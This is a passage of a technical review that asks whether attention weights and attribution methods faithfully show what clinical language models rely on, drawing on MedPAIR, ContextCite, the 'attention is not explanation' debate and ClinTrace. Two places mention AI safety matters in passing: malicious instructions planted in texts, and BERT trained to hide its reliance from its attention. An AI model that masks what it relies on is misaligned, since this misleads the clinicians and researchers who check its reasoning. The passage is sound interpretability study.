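where R(attention) is the Jaccard similarity between the language model's list and the features that Concare attended to most. If the language model lists low blood pressure, heart rate and glucose, and Concare's top features are these three and oxygen, the attention reward is 3/4.

This reward teaches the language model to *name* the features that Concare attends to, which may or may not be the ones behind the language model's own prediction. Despite its name, the reward never uses the language model's attention weights. Fang and colleagues say that extracting them during training would take too much computation, and that the two models' attention is hard to compare directly.

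The ablations give mixed evidence that the attention reward helps. For predicting deaths in one dataset, the full method with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had an AUC of 87.7%, compared with 85.2% without the reward. In a second dataset, the AUC was 77.2% with the reward and 75.6% without it, and the standard deviations were 4 to 5 points.

The full method also allows larger training updates when the model is uncertain about the clinical features. Without this adjustment, the version with the attention reward scored 80.8% on the first dataset and 66.2% on the second. DAPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, scored 85.7% and 73.9% from the same starting point, with neither the attention reward nor the adjustment. The attention reward therefore seems to help only when combined with the adjustment, and may lower scores without it.

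Fang and colleagues also shuffled the order of the features in the test records. Concare's performance fell sharply, while the trained language model's held up well, which is good evidence that the language model did not simply pick up Concare's dependence on order. The result also makes Concare a questionable guide to which features matter, since it may attend to a feature partly because of where it appears. A language model that has learned to match Concare's choices will list plausible features whether or not those choices are right, so its list can't serve as an independent check on its reasoning.

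## Comparing the model's focus with what clinicians mark as relevant

An independent check on a model's focus needs a standard from outside the model, and researchers usually get one from clinicians. Experts mark the parts of each record that matter for the diagnosis, and the researchers count how many of these also have high scores for the model. If experts mark k of a record's n segments, a simple measure is

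**Overlap = expert-marked segments among the model's top k / k**

Suppose a record has 20 sentences, experts mark eight, and five of those are among the model's top eight. The overlap is 63%. Eight sentences picked at random would overlap by 8/20, or 40%, on average, so chance could account for much of the agreement.

A model's focus is plausible when it overlaps heavily with what clinicians mark as relevant. Low overlap can show that the model is focusing on something irrelevant. The result also depends on whether the scores measure the model's attention to parts of the record or its reliance on them.

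### Sentence labels from 36 trainees

Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *MedPAIR*, sampled 2,000 multiple-choice questions about patient cases from four collections. They asked 36 physician trainees, most of them senior medical students, to answer the questions and then grade every sentence of each case:

- **High relevance:** the sentence is critical for answering correctly.
- **Low relevance:** it gives context or minor clues, and may help rule out alternatives.
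- **Irrelevant:** it has no bearing on the answer.

The team discarded the labels of trainees who had answered wrongly, which removed more than half of the 6,224 responses. They also dropped questions in which every sentence was highly relevant, leaving 1,300 questions. Each had one to three sets of labels, with an average of about two.

The team combined the labels by scoring them 1, 0.5 and 0 and taking the mean, and counted a mean above 0.66 as high relevance. One "high" (1) and two "lows" (0.5 each) average 0.67, so a sentence could count as highly relevant even when most trainees had chosen "low".

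No model should be expected to match such labels perfectly, because experts disagree about them. In *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (2025), clinicians who reviewed existing relevance labels for hospital notes agreed with 77.1% of them. Their most common change was from "essential" to "supplementary".

### How ContextCite scores a sentence

For three open models, Hao and colleagues scored the sentences with a method that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ContextCite*. It estimates how much the model's answer depends on each sentence:

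1. The model answers the question from the full text.
2. The software deletes a random set of sentences, keeping each one with a probability of one half, and measures how likely the model is to give the same answer from what remains.
3. It repeats this with other random sets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested between 32 and 256 repetitions.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the result from which sentences remain.

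The linear model is

**log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d**

Here p is the probability of the original answer, vᵢ is 1 if sentence i remains and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight wᵢ is that sentence's score. The left side is the log-odds of the answer, which can take any value, unlike a probability, which must be between 0 and 1.

Suppose that a model answers "Appendicitis", and that only two sentences affect this answer:

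| Sentences that remain | Probability of "Appendicitis" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| location of pain and normal lipase | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| location of pain only | 0.88 | 2.0 |
| normal lipase only | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| neither | 0.27 | −1.0 |

Removing the location lowers the log-odds by about 3 whether or not the lipase result remains, and removing the lipase result lowers them by about 1. The location's score is therefore about 3, and the lipase result's is about 1.

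The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. This works well because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough to score a text of 98 sentences.

The linear model can underestimate the importance of repeated information, which is common in medical records. If a record gives the location of the pain twice, deleting one mention changes little while the other remains. The importance is then split between the two sentences, and each may rank below a less important finding that appears only once.

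Hao and colleagues write that ContextCite scores "approximate the model's attention distribution across sentences", but the method doesn't use attention weights. It measures how much the model relies on each sentence, and *AttriBoT* (2024) describes it as approximating the effect of deleting each part of the text in turn.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with attention, averaging the attention weights over all heads and layers and adding them up for each sentence. Attention was nearly as good as ContextCite at finding the sentences whose removal affected the output of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but it did poorly for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. We therefore can't use the results for Hao and colleagues' three open models to determine how far the models' attention agrees with the trainees.

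### Agreement does not track accuracy

OpenAI's GPT-4o is a closed model, so Hao and colleagues gave it the same instructions as the trainees and asked it to grade the sentences three times per question. Its labels are self-reports, and they don't measure its attention or its reliance on the sentences.

The table shows each model's agreement with the trainees on highly relevant sentences alongside its accuracy on the questions. The accuracies are averages over the four collections, weighted by number of questions. They replace the paper's overall figures, several of which don't match its results for the separate collections. For example, the paper gives GPT-4o's overall accuracy on the full cases as 39.3%, but the weighted average is 60.7%.

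| Model | Agreement with trainees | Accuracy on full cases | Accuracy on highly relevant sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 65.9% | 44.5% | 59.9% |
| Qwen-14B | 56.2% | 44.5% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o (self-report) | 47.7% | 60.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen-72B | 44.9% | 53.1% | 61.5% |

The two models that agreed least with the trainees were the most accurate. On questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, Qwen-72B agreed with the trainees only 26.9% of the time but answered 89.3% correctly, while Llama-70B agreed 70.7% of the time and answered 77.9% correctly. Four models are too few to suggest that agreement is harmful, but these results cast doubt on using agreement as a proxy for accuracy. Qwen-72B may have answered many of these questions so reliably that deleting a sentence rarely made a difference, in which case its ranking of sentences would be mostly noise.

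Hao and colleagues conclude that the models and the trainees frequently disagree about relevance. They don't report how much agreement to expect by chance, so it is hard to tell how serious the disagreement is. If the models' lists typically covered half of each case, random lists would include 50% of the highly relevant sentences and Qwen-72B would be worse than random, but if they covered only a quarter, every model would be far better than random.

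The lists may have been long. In the paper's sample case, the trainees graded one of the four sentences as highly relevant and two as low relevance. Llama-70B's list has three sentences, which suggests the team set its length by counting both grades. Three sentences picked at random would include the highly relevant one 75% of the time.

Some agreement could also come from sentence position and length. The trainees and ContextCite both gave the highest ratings to the opening sentences of a case, which usually introduce the patient and the main complaint. Highly relevant sentences were also longer, averaging 21 words against 15 for the rest, and deleting a longer sentence removes more text.

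However, wrong answers could lower the agreement. ContextCite explains whatever answer the model gave, while the labels come from trainees who chose the correct diagnosis. A model that wrongly answers "Pancreatitis" would naturally rely on different sentences from a trainee who correctly answers "Appendicitis".

### The Spurious Rate

Hao and colleagues also tested whether models needed the sentences that trainees considered unimportant. They deleted the low-relevance and irrelevant sentences together, asked each question again and calculated

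**SR(f) = Σ 1[f(S) = Y and f(S⁺) ≠ Y] / Σ 1[f(S) = Y]**

Here f is the model, S is the full case, S⁺ contains only the highly relevant sentences, and Y is the correct answer. 1[…] is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over all questions. If a model answers 100 questions correctly and gets 10 of them wrong after all but the highly relevant sentences are deleted, its Spurious Rate is 10%.

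The published rates seem to use a different denominator. Llama-70B's 1.6% on MMLU matches 3 of all 193 questions, but no whole number out of the 150 or so that it answered correctly. Nearly all the other rates also match whole numbers of questions out of the full collections. Dividing them by the models' accuracy gives the rate that the formula defines, in brackets here:

| Model | MMLU | JAMA | MedBullets | MedXpertQA |
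|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 1.6% (2%) | 8.9% (19%) | 7.7% (16%) | 6.0% (40%) |
| Qwen-72B | 2.6% (3%) | 8.6% (15%) | 5.8% (9%) | 4.1% (25%) |
| Qwen-14B | 9.8% (14%) | 13.9% (27%) | 18.5% (45%) | 8.8% (47%) |
| GPT-4o | 2.1% (2%) | 6.5% (9%) | 4.8% (6%) | 4.1% (25%) |

The high rates on MedXpertQA are hard to interpret. Its questions have ten options, so guessing would score 10%, and the models scored only 15% to 19%. Many of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which almost any change to the text could overturn.

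Qwen-14B had the highest rate on every collection, even though it agreed with the trainees more than Qwen-72B did. This suggests that a model's agreement with the trainees is a poor guide to whether it needs the other sentences.

Calling the rate "spurious" also assumes that the deleted sentences shouldn't have affected the answer. For questions about diagnosis, the trainees' instructions assigned *low* relevance to findings that help rule diagnoses out. The normal lipase result in the invented emergency note would probably get this grade. A model that correctly used that result to reject pancreatitis, and changed its answer when the result was deleted, would raise the Spurious Rate.

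### Why deletion raised accuracy

Deleting the sentences raised accuracy overall, by 12 points for GPT-4o and about one point for Qwen-14B. Llama-70B's gain is uncertain because the text describes a decline on MMLU, but the table shows a 14-point rise.

Hao and colleagues argue that deleting sentences spared the models from distracting details. The labels may also have given away part of the answer. They came only from trainees who had answered correctly, so the remaining sentences were those that had seemed to support the correct option.

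On MedXpertQA, GPT-4o gained about as much accuracy when the team kept the sentences with the highest ContextCite scores for Qwen-72B (24.6 points) as when they kept those that trainees preferred (24.8 points). On the JAMA questions, which describe difficult cases from a medical journal, the trainees' choices helped more, raising accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 4.0 for the sentences with the highest scores.

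The sentences GPT-4o selected raised its accuracy on the JAMA questions by 10.4 points, although its selections agreed with the trainees' only 45.2% of the time. Different selections can evidently be about equally useful, so disagreement with experts doesn't necessarily mean that the model chose badly.

The *MedPAIR* project page describes a later analysis that pools 933 questions and counts unanswered ones as wrong. The analysis also uses paired tests, which compare results on the same questions and are better for judging the effect of a deletion.

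### Salient findings and discriminating findings

Overlap usually gives every marked finding the same weight, though some findings are much better than others at separating diagnoses. A finding is salient if clinicians or guidelines mark it as important. It is discriminating if it shifts the odds between the diagnoses under consideration. Doctors measure this with a likelihood ratio:

**Likelihood ratio = P(finding | disease) / P(finding | no disease)**

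**Odds after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio**

*Diagnosis of Acute Pancreatitis Using a Clinical Risk Score* (Ebell, 2025) reports that, among patients with acute abdominal pain, a lipase level above three times the normal limit occurs in 79% of those with pancreatitis and 11% of those without it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.79/0.11, or 7.2. If 23% of patients have pancreatitis, this result raises the probability to 68%. A level at or below that threshold has a likelihood ratio of 0.21/0.89, or 0.24, and lowers the probability to 7%.

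Every patient in this group has abdominal pain, so the likelihood ratio of the pain is 1 and the probability stays at 23%. The pain is a salient symptom of appendicitis, cholecystitis and pancreatitis, but it can't distinguish between them.

The location of the pain is more informative. The figures below for appendicitis and cholecystitis come from Cartwright and Knudson (2008), in *Evaluation of Acute Abdominal Pain in Adults*:

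| Finding | Diagnosis | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of appetite | appendicitis | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Fever | appendicitis | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Fever | cholecystitis | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Pain in the right lower abdomen | appendicitis | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Murphy's sign | cholecystitis | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Lipase above three times normal | pancreatitis | 7.2 | 0.24 |

Murphy's sign is pain that makes the patient stop breathing in when a doctor presses below the right ribs. Loss of appetite is a familiar symptom of appendicitis but barely changes the odds of having it. Fever makes both appendicitis and cholecystitis more likely, so it helps less in telling them apart than its likelihood ratio for either disease suggests.

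These ratios compare patients who have a disease with everyone else in the study, not with patients who have one of the other two diseases. *Role of Biomarkers in Diagnosis and Prognostic Evaluation of Acute Pancreatitis* notes that cholecystitis and appendicitis can also raise lipase. If 20% of cholecystitis patients had a level above three times normal, the ratio for pancreatitis against cholecystitis would be 0.79/0.20, or about 4. Yew, George and Allred (2023) point out in *Acute Abdominal Pain in Adults* that pancreatitis remains possible even after a normal result.

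Suppose experts mark five findings in a record: abdominal pain, nausea, fever, a raised white cell count and a very high lipase. A model that focuses on the first four and ignores the lipase result has an overlap of 80%, but it has missed the best evidence for pancreatitis. It could score just as well on many records without distinguishing the three diseases. The guideline findings that Li and colleagues used for attention training have the same weakness if they all count equally.

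Researchers could weight each finding by the absolute value of the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Abdominal pain would then count for 0 and the high lipase for 1.97. A normal lipase would count for 1.43, so a model would get credit for attending to evidence against a disease. Reliable ratios are hard to find for each pair of diagnoses, especially when findings occur together and their ratios can't simply be multiplied.

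### The value and limits of expert agreement

Comparing a model's focus with experts' judgments is most useful for finding a focus that is clearly wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in texts and found that ContextCite ranked them as the most influential part more than 95% of the time. A clinician would immediately see that such an instruction is irrelevant to a diagnosis. The same comparison could show that a model relies on a doctor's name or the layout of a form, even when its answers are correct.

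Ordinary disagreements are harder to judge. In the sample case from Hao and colleagues, a 29-year-old woman has low back pain, and the ten answer options are all disorders of the sacrum, the bone at the base of the spine. The only sentence that trainees graded as highly relevant gives her age, sex and back pain, which fit all ten options. Llama-70B also relied on her new job, which involves walking several miles a day. Hao and colleagues suggest that the model gave this detail too much weight, but neither the sentence the trainees chose nor the details the model relied on are enough to identify the correct disorder.

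Agreement between attention and expert labels shows only that the attention looks plausible. Agreement with ContextCite scores is stronger evidence because those scores estimate what the answer depends on, but a model can still rely on the right finding and misinterpret it.

### How readers respond to highlights and sources

Medical readers don't necessarily find attention highlights useful. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to each classify 200 research articles by study design. XLNet, a transformer, suggested a category, and the display highlighted words in the abstract according to the model's last-layer attention, averaged across heads.

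On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts' highest average rating for the highlights was about 3, while their average rating for the model's predicted probability was above 4. For systematic reviews, highlights shown as background colour scored 2.58 and those shown as bars under the words scored 1.75. Both displays presented the same kind of attention score, so the helpfulness ratings partly reflect the design of the display. The study was small and did not measure whether the highlights improved the experts' decisions.

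Supporting evidence can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with a model's answer and its cited sources. They judged whether each source supported the model's answer before making a final choice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 correct ones.

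When the model was right and a physician had initially been wrong, the physician switched to the model's answer in 77% of cases if a source seemed to support it and in 34% if none did. Apparent support was harmful when the model was wrong, as physicians who had initially been right kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases with such a source, compared with 23 of 25 without one.

The last comparison rests on 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supportive sources at random. Some wrong answers may have been more tempting for other reasons, which could have made their sources more persuasive too. The difference is still large enough to take seriously.

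Cited sources differ from attention maps, but Chanda and colleagues also point to earlier work in which heatmaps on medical images made radiologists quicker to accept both correct and incorrect diagnoses. Highlights that match a doctor's own view of the important findings could have a similar effect. Researchers could test this by showing doctors correct and incorrect diagnoses with sensible highlights, irrelevant highlights or none, and comparing how often the doctors accept the incorrect ones.

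## Whether attention tracks what changes the model's answer

If attention tracks reliance, removing a heavily attended finding should usually change the model's answer more than removing one that received little attention. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about how far this is true. Their first experiments used small networks with one or two attention layers close to the output, so they could replace or delete the attention weights and see whether the prediction changed.

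### Different weights, same prediction

The dispute began with Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*. They mainly studied LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that reads text word by word. Two of their tasks used hospital discharge summaries: detecting whether a patient had a billing code for diabetes, and telling acute from chronic anaemia. For a yes-or-no task, the network's prediction is

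**ŷ = σ(θ · Σ αₜhₜ)**

Here hₜ is the network's vector for the word at position t, αₜ is its attention weight, θ is a set of learned weights, and σ turns the result into a probability.

Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which is how quickly the prediction changes when the word's input changes slightly. The other was the change in the prediction when they left the word out. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ:

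**τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs**

τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On the two medical tasks, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.38 to 0.47, so the two measures put roughly 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On a task with newsgroup posts, τ averaged only about 0.1. The rankings from gradients and from leaving words out generally agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

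They then kept the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction, even when one word had held most of the attention. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the prediction the same, at a 1% chance that the review was positive. Jain and Wallace argue that highlighting "waste" to explain the prediction is misleading when a completely different highlight fits equally well.

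This can happen when θ · hₜ is similar for every word. If its values are 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 in a four-word text, any attention weights give an average between 1.9 and 2.1, so the probability stays between 0.87 and 0.89. An LSTM can easily produce such similar vectors because it passes information between words before the attention step, so the vector at "was" can already reflect the word "waste". In a simpler network that processes each word separately, τ between attention and gradients rose to 0.68–0.81 on the medical tasks.

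Diabetes was a partial exception even for the LSTM. When it predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction substantially, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same result. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words indicate diabetes almost by themselves, so the network needs to attend to them. The summaries of patients predicted not to have diabetes had no such words, and their attention weights could change with little effect on the prediction.

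### Erasing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested document classifiers by setting some attention weights to zero and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. For models that attend to whole sentences, they compared zeroing the weight of the most attended sentence with zeroing the weight of a random one. In 8% to 12% of documents, depending on the dataset, the predicted class changed when they zeroed the highest weight but not when they zeroed the random one. In about 1% to 3%, it changed only when they zeroed the random one. In 84% to 90%, neither change affected the prediction.

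Attention therefore did better than chance at finding influential sentences, but removing the top-ranked sentence rarely changed the model's answer. One reason is that documents repeat information, which also complicates ContextCite's scores. If several sentences mention sport, the classifier can still label the document "Sports" when any one of them is removed.

Serrano and Smith also erased items in order of attention until the model's predicted class changed, and compared this with other orders. One alternative ranked items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In all 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight often worked slightly better than the gradient alone. In models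 without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients, or better.

This comparison somewhat favours gradients, because the gradient with respect to an attention weight estimates the effect of lowering that weight, as the test does. But the test also makes the task easier for attention. Serrano and Smith erased vectors at the attention layer rather than words in the text, so attention only had to rank the mixed vectors it was applied to. They conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance and is not a fail-safe indicator.

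### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Besides, a prediction can have more than one explanation, so finding a second one doesn't make the first one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

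1. **Fix all the weights at the same value.** If the network does just as well, it didn't need attention, and its attention weights can't explain much.
2. **Train the network again from different random starting points.** This shows how much attention varies without anyone trying to change it.
3. **Give the weights to a simpler network** that sees each word in isolation. If they help, they contain information about which words matter for the task.
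4. **Train a second network, the adversary,** to match the first one's predictions while attending to different words.

The results of the first and third tests on the medical tasks are F1 scores, which fall with both missed cases and false alarms:

| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
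| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Simple network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Simple network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

Attention helped the LSTM on both tasks but added less than 0.01 on two news tasks. The simple network also did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights were not arbitrary. The second test weakened one of Jain and Wallace's results. For patients without diabetes, attention already varied a lot between eight training runs, so it is less surprising that very different weights could give the same prediction.

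The fourth test supports Jain and Wallace more than the title of the reply suggests. The adversary's loss was

**Loss = difference in predictions − λ · difference in attention**

where a larger λ pushes the attention further from the original. On diabetes, one adversary matched the original F1 score of 0.775, and its predictions differed by only 0.015 on average. Its attention differed by 0.41 on a scale (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) that runs from 0 to 0.69. A network can therefore *learn* to give nearly the same answers with quite different attention, although Wiegreffe and Pinter found that the differences were smaller than when Jain and Wallace adjusted each text separately.

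They argue that an adversary's weights are a worse explanation than the original weights, because the simple network usually performed poorly with them. The diabetes result supports this only weakly, since those weights came from a more extreme adversary whose own F1 score was only 0.690. The film review result is better evidence. The adversary still scored 0.905, but the simple network scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, compared with 0.905 with the original weights. For anaemia, however, the adversary's weights worked as well as the originals.

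The third test shows that attention picks out words that help predict the label. This doesn't mean attention faithfully shows which words the LSTM based a particular prediction on, because a word can be informative in general without affecting the answer for a given patient.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether people want plausible or faithful explanations, and that their results should make anyone looking for one true, faithful interpretation cautious. Later attempts to find alternative attention had mixed results. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversary method failed to produce different attention for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention may be harder to replace in such tasks, but one method's failure does not prove that no alternative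 exists. After all, Pruthi and colleagues had trained BERT to keep using pronouns with almost no attention on them.

### The same dispute over clinical notes

In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) repeated the experiments on longer medical texts. Their models predicted readmission, death within a year and 25 medical conditions for intensive care patients, as well as complications after hip and knee surgery. The τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.24 to 0.49 for the LSTMs and 0.55 to 0.89 for networks that process each word separately. In most cases they could change the attention without changing the prediction. For one patient with respiratory failure, very different attention moved the output only from 0.694 to 0.699.

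They also took a trained LSTM and replaced its attention with weights from logistic regression, which scores each word by how strongly it predicts the outcome, regardless of context. The table gives the AUC for each task:

| Task | No attention | Learned attention | Weights from logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
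| Knee surgery complications | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Medical conditions | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The LSTM had not been trained with the replacement attention weights, but its AUC fell by at most 0.05 and rose on one task. The replacement weights often differed considerably from the originals. Jain and colleagues conclude that treating attention as an explanation of predictions from clinical notes is unwarranted.

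However, removing attention lowered the AUC by 0.08 to 0.13, so the networks did depend on having it. The replacement weights also favoured words that predict the outcome, so a more cautious reading is that many different sets of weights work well if they fall on informative words. The replacement reduced performance more on another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when an outcome is rare. That area fell from 0.47 to 0.41 for death and from 0.58 to 0.48 for medical conditions.

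An attention map may highlight one set of informative words when the network would have made the same prediction from a different set. The map could still help a doctor find useful passages, but it wouldn't show which of them the prediction depended on.

### Whether gradients are a fair standard

Low agreement between attention and gradients is evidence against attention only if gradients are right. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared attention with five methods designed to score each word's importance. It used an LSTM and DistilBERT, a small transformer, and calculated the transformer's attention scores with attention rollout. Of the five methods, LIME fits a simple model to predictions on altered copies of a text. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as the input changes from a blank text to the real one. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal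 activity on the text with its activity on a blank one. The other two methods approximate SHAP, which divides a prediction among the words using a rule from game theory.

On DistilBERT, τ between attention and the other methods averaged 0.05 to 0.27 across methods and datasets. But most of the other methods hardly agreed with one another either. τ was 0.05 to 0.22 between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, and 0.04 to 0.18 between the two versions of SHAP, although both versions are meant to approximate the same quantity. If established methods disagree this much, we can't expect attention to match all of them.

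Neely and colleagues also object that τ counts every word equally. Two maps can highlight the same few words and still have a τ near zero because they rank the unimportant words differently. In one sentence about a dull film, nearly all the methods highlighted "technically", but their average τ was 0.01. Another objection is that a prediction may have several good explanations, so there may be no single correct ranking to agree with.

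These objections are convincing for transformers but less so for the LSTMs in the original dispute. When the LSTM classified film reviews, the five methods agreed with one another at a τ of 0.44 to 0.97, but with attention at only 0.11 to 0.25. Some of the high values came from pairs of closely related methods, but LIME works quite differently from the others and still agreed with them much better than attention did.

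Neely and colleagues suggest instead that people check whether explanations match their intuition for a given use. This would test whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful.

### Deletion tests on clinical models

Deleting features and checking the prediction avoids having to choose one scoring method as the standard. Researchers often use two scores:

**Comprehensiveness = p(all features) − p(without the top features)**

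**Sufficiency = p(all features) − p(only the top features)**

Here p is the probability the model gives to its original prediction. A faithful method should have high comprehensiveness, because deleting the features it ranks highest should lower p. It should also have low sufficiency, because keeping only those features should leave p almost unchanged.

By this standard, attention was a poor guide to which measurements mattered in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), which analyses models of repeated hospital measurements. On data from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database, attention's average comprehensiveness was 0.008, compared with 0.006 for random rankings and 0.057 for Integrated Gradients. Attention did worse than random rankings when only the top 10% of features were kept, a test in which a smaller drop in probability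 is better. The probability fell by 0.073 with attention, 0.052 with random rankings and 0.013 with Integrated Gradients.

*Can Attention Be Used to Explain EHR-Based Mortality Prediction Tasks* (2023) reports a result more favourable to attention. In similar deletion tests on models predicting death in patients with bleeding in the brain, attention beat SHAP. But the attention scores came from one network, while the SHAP scores came from logistic regression and a different network. These models may respond differently to deleted features, so the gap could reflect the models as much as the methods. A fairer test would apply both methods to the same network.

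In *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) tested whether attention is consistent across versions of the same model. They trained 1,000 versions of an LSTM with attention, each from different random starting values, to predict death and classify how severely ill patients were. For the same patient, the versions often attended to different measurements at different times. They conclude that attention is too unreliable to use for interpreting clinical decisions with this kind of data.

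The inconsistency is a practical problem, because the highlights a doctor sees would depend partly on the random values used at the start of training. It doesn't by itself show that attention is unfaithful. Two networks can reach the same prediction by relying on different measurements, such as heart rate in one and blood pressure in the other, and faithful attention maps should then differ. Deleting the most attended measurements from each network's input would show whether the differences in attention match differences in reliance.

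### Combining attention with other signals

Attention seems more useful when researchers combine it with a measure of its effect on the output. Edin, Maistro and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, did this for medical coding, where a model assigns billing codes to hospital notes. Their method, AttInGrad, scores token j as

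**s(j) = A(j) · ‖x(j) × gradient(j)‖**

where A(j) is the attention on the token for a given code, and x(j) is the token's input vector, multiplied entry by entry by its gradient. According to *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025), which uses the method to analyse a transformer-based coding model, AttInGrad did better than other gradient and deletion methods in tests of both faithfulness and plausibility.

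AttInGrad multiplies a token's attention weight by its gradient score, which lowers the rank of tokens that are high on only one of them. For example, a full stop with an attention weight of 0.40 and a gradient score of 0.01 gets 0.004, while a disease name with 0.10 and 0.60 gets 0.06. An attention sink such as the full stop could therefore rank first by attention and almost last by AttInGrad.

*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found similar benefits for models that predict death, length of stay and a dangerous complication of diabetes from MIMIC-IV records. The study tested a method that weights attention maps by their gradients on a transformer and a recurrent network with an added attention layer. Across the six combinations of model and task, the method beat random rankings every time and Integrated Gradients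 four times. It also ran about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients. The paper describes attention as a faithful tool "when leveraged properly", but it didn't test attention without gradients, so its results don't support plain attention maps.

In the same study, DeepLIFT and LIME each did worse than random rankings in three of nine combinations. This supports Neely and colleagues' doubts about judging attention by how well it agrees with such methods.

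A different approach is to learn which heads to trust. In 2025, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who had developed ContextCite, introduced a method for language models called AT2. It gives each head a coefficient:

**s(j) = Σ wₕAₕ(j)**

Here Aₕ(j) is head h's attention on token j. AT2 learns the coefficients wₕ from examples in which the researchers delete parts of the text and measure the change in the model's output. It can then estimate the effect of deletions from attention alone, about as accurately as methods that require many deletions for each new text.

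AT2 works only because attention contains some information about reliance, but it needs deletions to identify which heads are informative. Learning AT2's coefficients for Li and colleagues' models would show whether attention in their four selected heads also predicts what happens when clinical evidence is removed.

### Tracing clinical summaries to their sources

The best clinical results for plain attention come from summaries. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, used attention to find the source of each sentence in a model's summary and to flag sentences that might have no source. Their method, ClinTrace, works as follows:

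1. Split the source text into sentences.
2. For each token of the summary, average the attention weights over all layers and heads.
3. Add up the averaged attention on each source sentence, and assign the token to the sentence with the largest sum.
4. For each summary sentence, cite every source sentence to which a large enough share of its tokens was assigned.
5. Combine the winning sums from step 3 into a groundedness score for the summary sentence, for example by taking their mean.

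Yan and colleagues applied ClinTrace to 1,662 conversations between doctors and patients, 257 of which included an image, and to 1,603 chest X-ray reports. They used two models, Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3-8B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which had extra training on medical images and text. For the reports, the models read the radiologist's findings and wrote the "Impression", a short section that sums them up.

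Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, decided which source sentences supported each summary sentence. The table compares ClinTrace's citations with its decisions for the text-only cases. F1 here combines the share of cited sentences that are correct with the share of correct sentences that are cited:

| | Qwen3, X-rays | Qwen3, conversations | HuatuoGPT, X-rays | HuatuoGPT, conversations |
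|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinTrace, F1 | 92.2 | 88.5 | 97.2 | 94.1 |
| ClinTrace, exact matches | 75.6% | 60.6% | 92.2% | 58.2% |
| Model asked for its own citations, F1 | 28.5 | 34.1 | 32.6 | 41.9 |
| Random citations, F1 | 27.3 | 31.0 | 28.0 | 30.3 |

Using attention to find sources worked far better than asking the model to cite them. It also beat two methods that matched sentences by vector similarity, but these scored only 32 to 40, barely above random. Yan and colleagues used a stronger similarity model, designed for comparing sentences, in a later experiment, and it would have been a better comparison here.

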